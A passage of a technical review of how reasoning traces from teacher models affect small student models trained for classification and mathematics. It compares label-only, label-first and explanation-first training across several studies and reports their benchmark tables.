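| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |

GPT-4o, a much larger model that did not reason at length before answering, scored 9.3% on the AIME mathematics competition and 49.9% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. The smallest student scored three times as high on AIME but 16 points lower on GPQA Diamond, where knowledge counts for more. Distillation also worked better than having a student learn to reason without a teacher's examples. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead, the model reached only 47.0% on AIME.

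Newer student models have scored higher with less training data. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 448,000 samples from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The student scored 88.5% on AIME 2024, 83.3% on AIME 2025 and 68.4% on GPQA Diamond. It beat all six R1 students in the table above on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, the two tests they have in common, although it also had a newer starting model and a different teacher.

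Part of the method addresses the mismatch that teacher forcing creates between training and test time. Yan and colleagues had the trained student begin a response, then cut the response off at a random point and asked the teacher to finish it. Training on the teacher's endings gave the student practice in continuing from text it might write itself. This further improved accuracy and shortened the responses.

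A better teacher model does not always produce a better student. Ho and colleagues found that their students did better when the teacher was better, but *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that smaller students learned more from a smaller teacher's explanations, while larger students learned more from a larger teacher's.

These results show that a small model can learn to reason at length and score highly. It is unclear how much of the score comes from the reasoning, because neither DeepSeek nor Yan and colleagues report training the same models on the same questions with direct answers.

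### Matched comparisons

Boizard and colleagues compared training on answers that include reasoning with training on answers that don't. Their teacher was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be turned on or off. It answered each question both ways, producing 1.6 million pairs of answers, 1.3 million to general questions and 300,000 to mathematics questions. They then trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one kind of answer or the other. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks of general and mathematical questions, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

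The "direct" answers contained more than a bare label. In one mathematics example, the direct answer included worked steps and was 1,417 characters long, while the reasoning version was 11,225 characters long. So for mathematics, the experiment compared brief reasoning with long reasoning. The difference between long reasoning and a bare label could well be larger.

After training on general questions, student models that reasoned before answering did better than those that answered directly on open-ended questions, both general and mathematical, and on multiple-choice mathematics. On these tasks, reasoning students with 3 billion parameters matched or came close to direct-answer students with 14 billion. Reasoning helped less consistently on general multiple-choice questions, where direct answers remained competitive for the smallest models.

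That is a strong result for reasoning when model size is limited, but reasoning also uses more compute. Boizard and colleagues asked which models lay on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no model in the study matched their accuracy with less compute. A later version of the paper, retitled *Scale or Reason?*, extends the test to 18 benchmarks. Direct-answer models were on or near the frontier in most cases. Reasoning models reached it only on open-ended tasks and only with at least 7 billion parameters. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, a larger model that answers directly was usually the better use of the same compute.

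Students achieved some of the gain without training entirely on reasoning. Those trained first on direct answers and then on reasoning got most of the improvement with a reasoning share of 25% to 50%. Students trained on a mixture from the start became more accurate but kept their answers short when reasoning made up less than half of it. Supporters of chain-of-thought augmentation can also cite this result, because the students had learned from long reasoning that they did not write at test time. Once reasoning exceeded half of the mixture, the students switched abruptly to long answers.

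*The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gives a less favourable comparison. It tested ways of preparing explanations for training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Across seven text datasets, the model averaged 42.80% after training without explanations and 41.81% after training on the teacher's ordinary explanations. Training on the explanations raised its score by about 4 points on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA and nearly 7 on Date Understanding, but lowered it from 35.42% to 23.92% on ANLI. Prompting the original model to reason gave a higher average, 45.90%, than either kind of training. Another baseline row in the same table mixes figures from the two kinds of training, so the one-point difference between their averages deserves little weight.

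The average rose to 57.58% when the training data included several explanations for each question. It reached 66.45% when the teacher also reversed each question, so that the student learned to reason from the answer back to the facts as well. Zhang and colleagues did not give label-only training equivalent extra material, but Ho and colleagues also saw gains from multiple explanations. One explanation per question may be too little to teach a model to reason reliably.

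### Asking for reasoning is not the same as training for it

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label-only model gains the benefits of reasoning when asked to reason at test time. They used models that read both images and text. Each model saw an image and a message such as "Make coffee at home" and had to judge whether the image was persuasive. The labels came from people's ratings, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which at least 75% of the raters' votes agreed. This left about 823 training examples and 206 test examples in each of five random splits.

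The teachers explained each training example in response to seven prompts. Some prompts asked for evidence on both sides, and others only for evidence that the image was persuasive. Some asked about the whole scene and others about details. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on persuasive images and on unpersuasive ones. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

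| Student | Before training, direct | Before training, reasoning first | Label-only, direct | Trained to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.2 | 61.9 | 74.6 | 75.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65.2 | 56.9 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.7 | 55.2 | 72.1 | 75.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.6 | 52.0 | 72.9 | 72.5 |

When Lee and colleagues asked the label-only models to reason first, balanced accuracy fell by 5.5 to 9.4 points across the four models. LLaVA failed to produce an explanation in 86.4% of cases and Qwen in 13.4%. Qwen also called 68.1% of the images persuasive, although the two labels were about equally common. Before any training, the models also tended to treat an image as persuasive because it showed something mentioned in the message. One cited a coffee machine as evidence that an image was persuasive, although people had found that image unpersuasive.

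Training models to reason first removed the penalty but gave little advantage over label-only training, except for Gemma, which gained 3.6 points. The students that reasoned also learned from about 5,700 explanations, roughly seven for each labelled example. The task has two possible answers and no obvious chain of intermediate results, so the computation argument gives no reason to expect a large gain.

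Results were just as mixed for models that predict which research ideas will succeed. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 63.43% on an independent test set after fine-tuning on answers alone. Of four versions trained to reason, all with some reinforcement learning, two did worse (56.46% and 61.83%) and two did better (65.94% and 67.49%).

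### Inspecting the reasoning

Besides accuracy, another reason to train models to reason first is that people may be able to check a decision by reading the explanation, if the model bases its answer on that explanation. Label-first and separate-task training don't allow this check, because the explanation has no influence on the label. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) chose explanation-first training for this reason in *SCOTT*.

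Training a model to reason before it answers does not guarantee that its explanation reflects how it reached the answer. In a sample of 100 explanations by GPT-3, 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. A student model trained on such text may learn that the explanation is largely unrelated to the answer. It can then guess the answer from familiar patterns in the question and write an explanation that played no part in the guess.

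SCOTT addresses both problems. To get more relevant explanations, the researchers gave the teacher the right answer $a^*$ and compared its token probabilities with those it produced when given a wrong answer $a'$ (or none). At each position they chose the token $t_i$ that maximised

$$\log P(t_i \mid q, a^*, t_{<i}) + \log\frac{P(t_i \mid q, a^*, t_{<i})}{P(t_i \mid q, a', t_{<i})}$$

where $q$ is the question together with its prompt. The second term favours words that are likely only because of the right answer, so generic remarks lose out. For the question of whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, the ordinary method produced the observation that the back is not a fruit. The new one explained that a person needs their spine to support their body. Human judges found that 63% of the new explanations supported the answer, up from 48%.

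To make the student rely on its explanation, Wang and colleagues also had the teacher argue for wrong answers. They showed the student one of these arguments, $r'$, and trained it to give the matching wrong answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_i \log P(a'_i \mid q, r', a'_{<i})$$

A marker in the input signaled when the student was doing this exercise. Because the same question now appeared with different answers, the student had to use the explanation to choose an answer.

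The researchers measured faithfulness by how much the explanation helped another model predict the student's answer. Their students, T5 models with 3 billion parameters, scored higher on this measure than students trained in the ordinary way and were about as accurate. Correcting their explanations also improved their answers more than correcting the other students' explanations did. But a student that follows its explanation closely will also follow a bad one, so the explanation and answer can agree, and score well on this measure, when both are wrong.

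A right answer is weak evidence that the reasoning was sound. Ho and colleagues found mistakes in 27.6% of the Date Understanding explanations that had led their teacher model to the right answer. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) examined the problem in student models in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. They used rules to break questions into smaller steps so they could check each one automatically. They trained some models on correct steps and others on incorrect steps, always with the right final answer. Correct reasoning led to a correct answer on only 28% of the test problems, and incorrect reasoning did not necessarily reduce accuracy.

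Bhambri and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate different kinds of reasoning on a five-point scale. Training on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 produced the most accurate student models, but people found that reasoning the hardest to interpret, with ratings averaging 3.39 for interpretability and 4.59 for mental effort. The step-by-step breakdowns were much easier to follow, but student models trained on them were less accurate.

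The findings of SCOTT and the later study are compatible because the two tested different things. In SCOTT, Wang and colleagues showed that special training can make a model's answer depend more on its explanation. Bhambri and colleagues showed that without this dependence, one can infer little about the reasoning from a correct answer. Someone checking a decision needs an explanation that is true, that influenced the answer and that is readable. None of these studies achieved all three.

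Changing a model's reasoning can show how much it influences the model's decisions. *Why2Speak* (2026) does this with a model that decides whether to intervene. Without its reasoning, the model intervened almost every time. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed even more decisions, so extra tokens alone could not replace it. Restoring the first half of the original reasoning moved the decisions back towards those the model had made with the full reasoning. The content therefore mattered, but its effect was modest once the researchers accounted for the disruption to the format.

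After training, Lee and colleagues' student models wrote explanations that better matched the images and the models' own answers. However, the models' decisions became less sensitive to changes in the details that the explanations cited.

Bhambri and colleagues recommend separating the reasoning used to train a model from the explanation shown to users. Users would get clearer text, and developers could keep whatever reasoning gives the best accuracy. But if the model writes the explanation after it has answered, reasoning first loses its main advantage for inspection.

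## The case for training on labels alone

Many classification tasks need no intermediate steps. A single word or phrase can determine whether a film review is favourable or whether a comment supports a proposal. Supporters of label-only training argue that, on such tasks, the model has to learn which cues go with which label, and that enough labelled examples can teach it this directly. Explanations give the model a second thing to learn, and a model that writes one before answering has another chance to make a mistake.

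In training, the label and the explanation act on the same weights. Let $g_y$ be the gradient of the label loss, the direction of change in the weights that would raise that loss fastest, and let $g_r$ be the gradient of the explanation loss. A small training step of size $\eta$ that lowers the sum of the two losses changes the label loss by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} \approx -\eta\left(\lVert g_y\rVert^2 + g_y \cdot g_r\right)$$

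Label-only training has only the first term. Training on explanations as well adds the second, which is positive when learning the explanation helps the model predict the label, zero when the two are unrelated and negative when they conflict. Much of an explanation is phrasing and background, so supporters of label-only training expect this term to be small or negative, while the extra text takes up some of the model's limited capacity.

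At test time the argument applies only to models that reason first. Suppose such a model writes a sound explanation with probability $s$, and then answers correctly with probability $u$ after a sound explanation and $v$ after a faulty one. Its accuracy is $su + (1-s)v$. It beats a model that answers directly with accuracy $a$ only if

$$s > \frac{a-v}{u-v}$$

If $a$ is 0.94, $u$ is 0.98 and $v$ is 0.3, more than 94% of the explanations must be sound for reasoning first to be worthwhile. When the baseline is already high, an explanation can raise accuracy only slightly but can lower it a lot.

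### Thirty-four Chinese datasets

Shi and colleagues ran the broadest test of this argument. They collected 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of language-understanding task, such as judging sentiment or deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. They then used Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo model to generate 252,507 explanations for the training examples, including the correct label in each prompt.

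The researchers took care to get good explanations. Before the main run, they found that showing the teacher the label improved its explanations, as long as the label was correct. In one trial, they gave it two equivalent questions about the meaning of "lily", with the false label "unmatched". It generated an explanation that the questions asked the same thing but might differ in some broader context. To avoid such cases, the researchers had three commercial models vote on the labels and had people review disagreements. They also discarded explanations that ended in the wrong label and edited those that mentioned being given a label.

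They trained Qwen1.5 chat models of four sizes and tested them on new examples of their training task. The table gives average scores, mostly accuracy in percent, over five kinds of task. All models except the explanation-first ones answered directly. Mix and Align are the two versions of separate-task training, and only Align keeps long explanations from outweighing the labels.

| Training method | 0.5 billion | 1.8 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
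|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 73.39 | 80.55 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Label-first | 68.09 | 75.44 | 84.42 | 89.88 |
| Explanation-first | 61.25 | 67.95 | 80.02 | 87.03 |
| Separate tasks, Mix | 70.47 | 77.96 | 86.98 | 90.99 |
| Separate tasks, Align | 77.03 | 83.49 | 88.81 | 91.78 |

Label-only training scored higher at every model size than both formats that join the explanation and the label. With 7 billion parameters, explanation-first training scored 8.5 points lower than label-only training, and label-first training scored 4.1 points lower. Only Align scored higher than labels alone, by 3.6 points with 0.5 billion parameters and by 0.3 points with 7 billion, though the 0.3-point margin is small enough to be chance.

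Scores fell most on the tasks with the longest explanations. On commonsense reading comprehension, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.45 after label-only training, 77.32 after label-first training and 68.33 after explanation-first training. On topic classification, where explanations were shorter, label-first training lowered the score by only 0.4 points. This fits the idea that the model learns too little about the label when explanations are long.

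Mix and Align help separate the possible causes. At 7 billion parameters, separating the tasks (Mix) gained 2.6 points over label-first training, and balancing the losses as well (Align) gained another 1.8. But when Shi and colleagues gave the label only a quarter of the weight, the same model scored 88.09, slightly below the baseline. They did not test a label-first target with a balanced loss, so the poor label-first results may be due more to the weighting than to the order.

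Shi and colleagues also studied how reasoning first goes wrong. They sampled 200 questions from each of two tasks, choosing questions that an Align-trained model with 7 billion parameters got right when answering directly but wrong after reasoning. Annotators sorted the errors into four types: misunderstanding the text, faulty logic, misuse of context and misread grammar. Misunderstanding the text was the most common.

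One test item was a comment on a proposed ban on motorcycles and electric bikes: "Support, was hit by an electric cycle on the sidewalk." The writer supports the ban. The model's reasoning misread "support" as support for riding on the sidewalk, and its later steps followed logically from that mistake to the conclusion that the writer opposed the ban. Shi and colleagues argue that reasoning on these tasks works through the whole text, including irrelevant parts, and that each part is another chance to misread something. The sample contains only questions on which reasoning did worse, so it can't show how often reasoning corrects a misreading.

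### Eighteen English datasets

Explanation-first training had similarly mixed results in English. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 18 datasets, with up to 20,000 explained examples from each. The explanation-first model beat the label-only model by more than 40 accuracy points on all four arithmetic datasets and did better on two sets of science questions. It did worse on 11 of the 18, including tests of sentiment, topic and paraphrase. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the prompts for the explanations didn't change which datasets gained and which lost.

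They also replaced each explanation with a blank sequence of the same length, which brought accuracy back to the level of label-only training. The content of the explanations had therefore lowered accuracy, not the delay before the answer or the extra computation.

They examined 100 questions that only the label-only model had answered correctly, and their account of the errors looks different from Shi and colleagues'. They judged that the explanation was logically wrong in 57 cases, missed the point in 18 and merely repeated the question in 23. In the other 2, the answer contradicted a sound explanation. But the two groups may mostly be using different names for similar errors. Their example of bad logic is the model's response to the sentence "Jeffrey always stays up later than Hunter to watch TV because _ wakes up late". The model explained that the other person wakes up late, which Shi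 and colleagues might well have called a misunderstanding.

Some reported losses from reasoning are weaker evidence for training on labels alone, because the model failed to give a usable answer. In *GRADE* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI tutors, turning on a fine-tuned model's reasoning cut one classification score from 0.72 to 0.22 because the model wrote free-form solutions to mathematics problems instead of labels. With more varied training data, the score returned to 0.72.

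### Predicting dementia

In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues tested explanation-first training on predicting from a person's health history whether they would be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. The data covered 42,566 people, of whom 8,802 later had such a diagnosis. Each history listed earlier illnesses, test results and habits with the person's age at the time. There were 1,167 possible entries, but the average history had fewer than 18. No single entry determines the outcome, so the model has to learn how much weight to give many weak cues.

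GPT-5.4 was given each person's outcome and wrote two kinds of explanation, one a short paragraph and the other in three set steps. The researchers trained two base models on three target formats (the label alone, or either kind of explanation followed by the label), using three amounts of data and four learning rates, which produced 72 trained models. They tested each model with seven ways of choosing tokens, for a total of 504 configurations.

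The main measure was ROC-AUC, the same quantity as the AUROC used for CLSGen. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of true cases a model catches against the share of non-cases it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for a positive prediction varies. Here it equals the chance that a future patient scores higher than someone who stays free of the disease, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two future patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other people score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The future patient scores higher in four of the six pairs and ties in one, so the ROC-AUC is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

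Label-only models averaged 0.734, compared with 0.604 for explanation-first models trained on paragraphs and 0.592 for those trained on steps. The best explanation-first configuration scored 0.698, below the label-only median of 0.755. The best label-only configuration scored 0.849. It identified 91 of the 189 future patients in the test set with 26 false alarms, while the best model trained on paragraphs identified 77 with 86 false alarms.

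More data widened the gap between label-only training and training on explanations. As the training set grew from about 1,500 to 15,300 examples, the average rose by 0.064 with labels alone (from 0.707 to 0.771), by 0.030 with paragraphs and by a negligible 0.005 with steps. A base model built for reasoning didn't narrow the gap either. Qwen3-8B did better than the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after label-only training (0.750 against 0.719) but worse after training on paragraphs (0.587 against 0.620).

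Su and colleagues repeated the comparison for cardiovascular disease, with one model and one training run. Label-only training again had the higher ROC-AUC (0.669 versus 0.632). However, the label-only model rarely predicted the disease, and it identified only about 5 of the 171 future patients, compared with 21 for the explanation-first model. The label-only model was better at ranking people by risk, but it would need a lower cut-off for its yes-or-no predictions to be useful.

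### Were the explanations bad?

Poor explanations could account for the dementia results, so Su and colleagues had a clinical expert rate a sample of them for logic, medical correctness, relevance to dementia and faithfulness to the record. Average ratings ranged from 7 to 8.67, presumably out of ten. The expert found correct interpretations of the diagnoses and no invented evidence.

The researchers also put five explained examples into the prompts of untrained models. Average ROC-AUC rose to 0.648, from 0.552 with no examples and 0.563 with only a request to reason. They take this as a sign that the explanations contain useful information. But the comparison didn't include a prompt with the same five examples and no explanations, so the labelled examples alone might have produced the gain.

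A medically sound explanation linking a person's history to an outcome can still be a poor guide to prediction, because many of the risk factors it names are also common among people who stay healthy. The label-only model gave its highest scores to people with a history of delirium, Parkinson's disease or cerebrovascular disease. The explanation-first model gave more weight to signs of general ill health, such as eye disorders and duodenal ulcers.

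The label-only model correctly classified 119 people whom the explanation-first model got wrong. For 77 of them, the explanation-first model wrongly predicted dementia, treating factors such as smoking or a high body-mass index as enough. The other 42 later developed dementia, but the model missed them, noting that their records contained no dementia diagnosis. Every record stopped before any such diagnosis, so its absence was not evidence either way. The teacher was told to explain why the records of people who stayed free of dementia lacked strong signs of it, which may have encouraged this mistake.

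### The same explanations after the label

Su and colleagues then moved the paragraph explanations to the other side of the label without changing their text. The table also gives PR-AUC, which summarises the share of positive predictions that are correct as the model catches more of the true cases. Guessing would score about 0.22 on this test set.

| Base model | Measure | Label-only | Explanation-first | Label-first |
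|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ROC-AUC | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PR-AUC | 0.473 | 0.390 | 0.567 |
| Qwen3-8B | ROC-AUC | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |
| Qwen3-8B | PR-AUC | 0.516 | 0.404 | 0.505 |

Label-first training recovered all the performance that explanation-first training had lost. It is less certain that it also beat label-only training. With 189 future patients in the test set, a ROC-AUC near 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.02, and on Qwen3-8B the label-first model had a slightly lower PR-AUC than the label-only model. A cautious reading is that explanations after the label did no harm and may have helped.

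Stronger evidence of a benefit comes from another field. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained a 400-million-parameter model to judge whether prompts to a chatbot were safe. Some versions learned only the verdict, and others learned the verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. The researchers used both full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA, the reason raised balanced accuracy from 78.7% to 82.7%. With full fine-tuning, balanced accuracy was 81.3% without the reason and 82.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing the reason with a fixed sentence of about the same length brought no gain with LoRA.

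These results don't fit the argument about capacity well. LoRA trained about 8 million weights here, and full fine-tuning trained 396 million. If learning explanations left less capacity for learning labels, adding explanations should have hurt LoRA most, yet LoRA gained at least as much as full fine-tuning. But part of that gain may come from a weak baseline. The verdict-only LoRA model scored 1.7 points higher at half the learning rate, and Alderete and colleagues didn't retrain the version with reasons at that rate.

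Shi and colleagues' label-first models lost several points, whereas Alderete and colleagues' models gained. The length of the added text is one plausible reason. It averaged about 34 tokens in Alderete and colleagues' study, while Shi and colleagues allowed explanations of up to about 1,000. The studies also differ in language, task and model, so this comparison can't show whether length caused the difference.

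### Explanations written with the answer known

Su and colleagues attribute the effect of order to the mismatch that arises when the teacher knows the answer. The teacher wrote its explanation $r$ from both the record $x$ and the correct label $y$, but at test time an explanation-first student has to write one from the record alone. Label-first training keeps the teacher's order, in which the label comes before the explanation.

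Even a student that learned its training data perfectly would have a problem. Its explanations would follow the distribution

$$p(r \mid x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,p_{\text{teacher}}(r \mid x, y)$$

which amounts to picking a label at random according to its probability and then arguing for it. Take someone with a 30% risk of dementia. A label-only model can give a score of 0.3. The explanation-first student would write a case for dementia three times in ten and a case against it seven times in ten, and would then score the person near 1 or near 0, because the explanation gives the label away. Its answers would be right $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 58\%$ of the time for such people, compared with 70% for always choosing the likelier label. Always picking the most probable token removes the randomness, but the student still commits to one side before it gives a score.

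The assumption that an explanation gives the label away is realistic. When Alderete and colleagues masked the verdict words in their models' reasons, a classifier could still recover the verdict about 97% of the time.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much it hurts distillation to show the teacher the answer in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems in two ways, either given only the problem or also given the answer and required to write reasoning that reached it. They kept only reasoning with the correct final answer and trained a copy of the same model on each set.

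| Test | Answer hidden from teacher | Answer shown to teacher | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

How early the answer appeared in the reasoning contributed to the loss. In 47% of the texts written with the answer in view, it came up in the first fifth, compared with 27% of the texts written with the answer hidden. A student trained on only those early-answer texts scored 29.8 points below one trained on answer-hidden reasoning for the same problems. Deleting the single line that first gave the answer recovered 24.6 of those points. Length did not explain the loss. The reasoning written with the answer in view was shorter, but when the researchers cut the answer-hidden reasoning to match, the student still scored 95.0 on MATH-500.

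The wording of the request mattered more than whether the teacher model was given the answer. When the prompt included the answer but told the teacher to derive it first, the accuracy loss on MATH-500 fell from 16.2 points to 4.3. With two more neutral instructions, the loss was about 1 point. A teacher given the answer can therefore still write usable explanations if asked to solve the problem rather than justify the result.

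An obvious remedy, telling the teacher to hide the answer, may make matters worse. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much the answer steers the teacher at each token:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y, r_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the teacher's uncertainty about the next token, so the formula gives the average drop in uncertainty when the answer is visible. Telling the teacher not to reveal the answer raised this quantity from 47.5 to 52.5 on a normalised scale. Having the teacher first write an abstract outline, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" but no values, lowered it to 33.3.

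Students trained on the outline-based explanations also did better than those trained on ordinary explanations written with the answer known. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 before training, 33.3% after training on ordinary explanations, and 40.0% after training on outline-based ones, or 44.2% when the researchers had also fine-tuned the teacher to write the outlines. The training questions contained little competition mathematics, though, and that, rather than the visible answer, may explain much of the fall. In a smaller comparison on general chatbot requests, reasoning written without the answer scored only 1.2 points higher than reasoning written with it (45.2 against 44.0).

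This mismatch can't account for every loss from explanation-first training. Zhu and colleagues apparently did not show their teacher the answer, but let it try each question up to ten times until it got the label right. Explanation-first training still did worse on 11 datasets. Hsieh and colleagues' teacher didn't see the answer either, and their explanation-first student fell below the baseline on CommonsenseQA. However, discarding explanations that end in a wrong answer is a milder way of using the answer, since it also favours reasoning that the student may be unable to reproduce.

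Lee and colleagues found no loss on MMLU or GPQA Diamond, two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. Their students had trained only on mathematics, so this result shows that the damage did not spread to multiple-choice questions, but not what would happen to a student trained on explanations of such questions.

### Which claim survives

The claim against explanation-first targets is well supported for tasks that depend on weighing cues, with evidence from two languages, medical records and models of up to 32 billion parameters. In the dementia study, neither more data nor a better base model fixed the problem with explanation-first training. The claim does not extend to arithmetic, where Zhu and colleagues' explanation-first models gained more than 40 points.

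The broader claim that explanations in themselves get in the way of learning the label does not hold. The same text that lowered the dementia scores did no harm when it came after the label. Align beat label-only training at all four sizes, and a one-sentence reason improved the safety classifier. But gains from explanations on these tasks are often small and depend on length and weighting, so a developer has to show them against a well-tuned label-only model.

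Label-only training also has drawbacks that accuracy does not measure. In *TLRD* (2026), a study of predictions from tabular data, some label-only models were competitive but had almost completely lost the ability to explain their predictions. When asked for a reason, they often returned only a label or malformed text. On one dataset, a label-only 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored lower when it had to explain its predictions than it had before fine-tuning.

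Another cost is overconfidence. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and treated the share that agreed with the most common one as the model's confidence. They then sorted questions into groups $B_m$ by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

where $N$ is the total number of questions. A model that is 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3. Explanation-first training gave a lower error than label-only training on 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five with the largest improvement, the average error was 0.506 after label-only training and 0.059 after explanation-first training. Most of these were arithmetic datasets, where the label-only model was also much less accurate, so the difference is likely to be smaller on tasks that suit it.

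The choice can also depend on the model. In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), a study of monitoring industrial equipment, leaving out the explanations lowered the performance of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 5.2%, but slightly improved that of a Ministral model of the same size. The paper recommends trying fine-tuning on direct answers before paying for explanations.

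## Which part of an explanation produces the gain

An explanation placed after the label can raise accuracy only by changing the model's weights, but this does not show which part of the text produces the gain. One question in QuaRel, a set of two-option questions about physical comparisons, asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster. The teacher explained that bodybuilders typically have more strength, which could translate into a faster throw. A student might learn from the reasoning from one clause to the next, or it might need only the word "strength", which connects the question to the label. It might benefit merely because the text agrees with the label. Or the content might be irrelevant, and any text would help by making the target longer.

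Researchers can test these possibilities by replacing the explanation with text that lacks one or more of them.

| Replacement for the explanation | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The same words in random order | The words, and so most of the agreement with the label | The reasoning |
| The explanation of another item with the same label | Agreement with the label | Everything specific to the item |
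| The explanation of another item, whatever its label | The style and vocabulary of explanations | Agreement as well |
| Random dictionary words, different for each item | Length, and text that is hard to predict | All relevant content |
| One fixed sentence for every item | Length | All relevant content, and any difficulty in predicting the text |

The last two rows differ in how predictable their text is, and this matters. A student soon memorises a fixed sentence, which then adds almost nothing to the loss, but random words stay unpredictable however long training lasts.

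### Shuffled, masked and missing words

Wadhwa and colleagues ran a set of these tests in 2024. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct each training question with its right answer, asked for an explanation, and trained three small models on the results. The table gives percentage accuracy on CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA and QuaRel.

| Dataset | Student | Label-only | Explanation-first | Label-first | Explanation-first, shuffled | Label-first, shuffled |
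|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-2 | 63.11 | 67.20 | 70.92 | 34.56 | 69.56 |
| CommonsenseQA | Phi-1.5 | 67.77 | 70.83 | 72.56 | 19.37 | 72.19 |
| CommonsenseQA | Gemma-2B | 68.53 | 70.61 | 72.64 | 25.80 | 71.13 |
| OpenbookQA | GPT-2 | 60.20 | 69.71 | 70.26 | 41.64 | 70.15 |
| OpenbookQA | Phi-1.5 | 56.81 | 63.49 | 72.49 | 38.81 | 69.51 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2B | 58.15 | 65.85 | 68.93 | 35.17 | 67.28 |
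| QuaRel | GPT-2 | 59.05 | 66.27 | 71.04 | 32.88 | 70.56 |
| QuaRel | Phi-1.5 | 76.82 | 79.99 | 81.36 | 45.28 | 81.01 |
| QuaRel | Gemma-2B | 73.39 | 74.90 | 78.16 | 20.52 | 76.50 |

Label-first training did best in all nine comparisons. On average, it beat the label-only baseline by 8.3 points, while explanation-first training beat the baseline by 5.0. Li and colleagues had gained at most 2.6 points when they trained T5 on similar material, and the method of *Distilling Step-by-Step!* gained about one point on CommonsenseQA. The larger gains that Wadhwa and colleagues found may come partly from weak baselines, because they used a single learning rate throughout and did not tune the label-only models separately.

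The explanation-first result is also a poor test of reasoning before answering, because at least some of the explanations open with "The answer is B because". A student that writes one of these gives its answer before any reasons.

Shuffling the words lowered the label-first students' scores by only 1.2 points on average, so they kept about 86% of their gain. The explanation-first students' scores fell sharply. On QuaRel, all three scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they often failed to give a readable answer.

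The two orders react so differently because an explanation-first student has to write the scrambled text before it can answer. The average explanation had 36 tokens. If all of them are different, they can appear in $36! \approx 3.7 \times 10^{41}$ orders, so even a student that knew exactly which tokens were coming would face

$$\log_2(36!) \approx 138 \text{ bits}$$

of uncertainty about their order, or almost 4 bits per token. No amount of training can reduce this. At test time the student produces a jumble of its own and bases its label on that, although in training it saw only the teacher's jumbles.

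A label-first student gives its answer before the explanation, so errors in the explanation can't affect the answer. In training, it can still lower its loss by learning which words belong with which question, even though it can't learn their order. For example, it has to make "strength" more probable after a question about throwing, and learning such associations may be what helps.

Wadhwa and colleagues then replaced between 10% and 90% of the tokens in the explanations with a mask symbol. With up to about 20% masked, both kinds of student lost little. At 60%, the explanation-first students scored below the baseline and often wrote long runs of mask symbols until they reached the length limit. The label-first students kept some of their gain until more than 60% of the text was masked, then dropped to the baseline but not below it. Masking didn't shorten the explanations, so length alone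 brought no gain when the explanation came after the label.

### A handful of words

To find out which words mattered, the researchers used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each token contributes to a model's output. It moves the input from a neutral starting point $x'$ to the real text $x$ in $p$ small steps and averages the gradients along the way:

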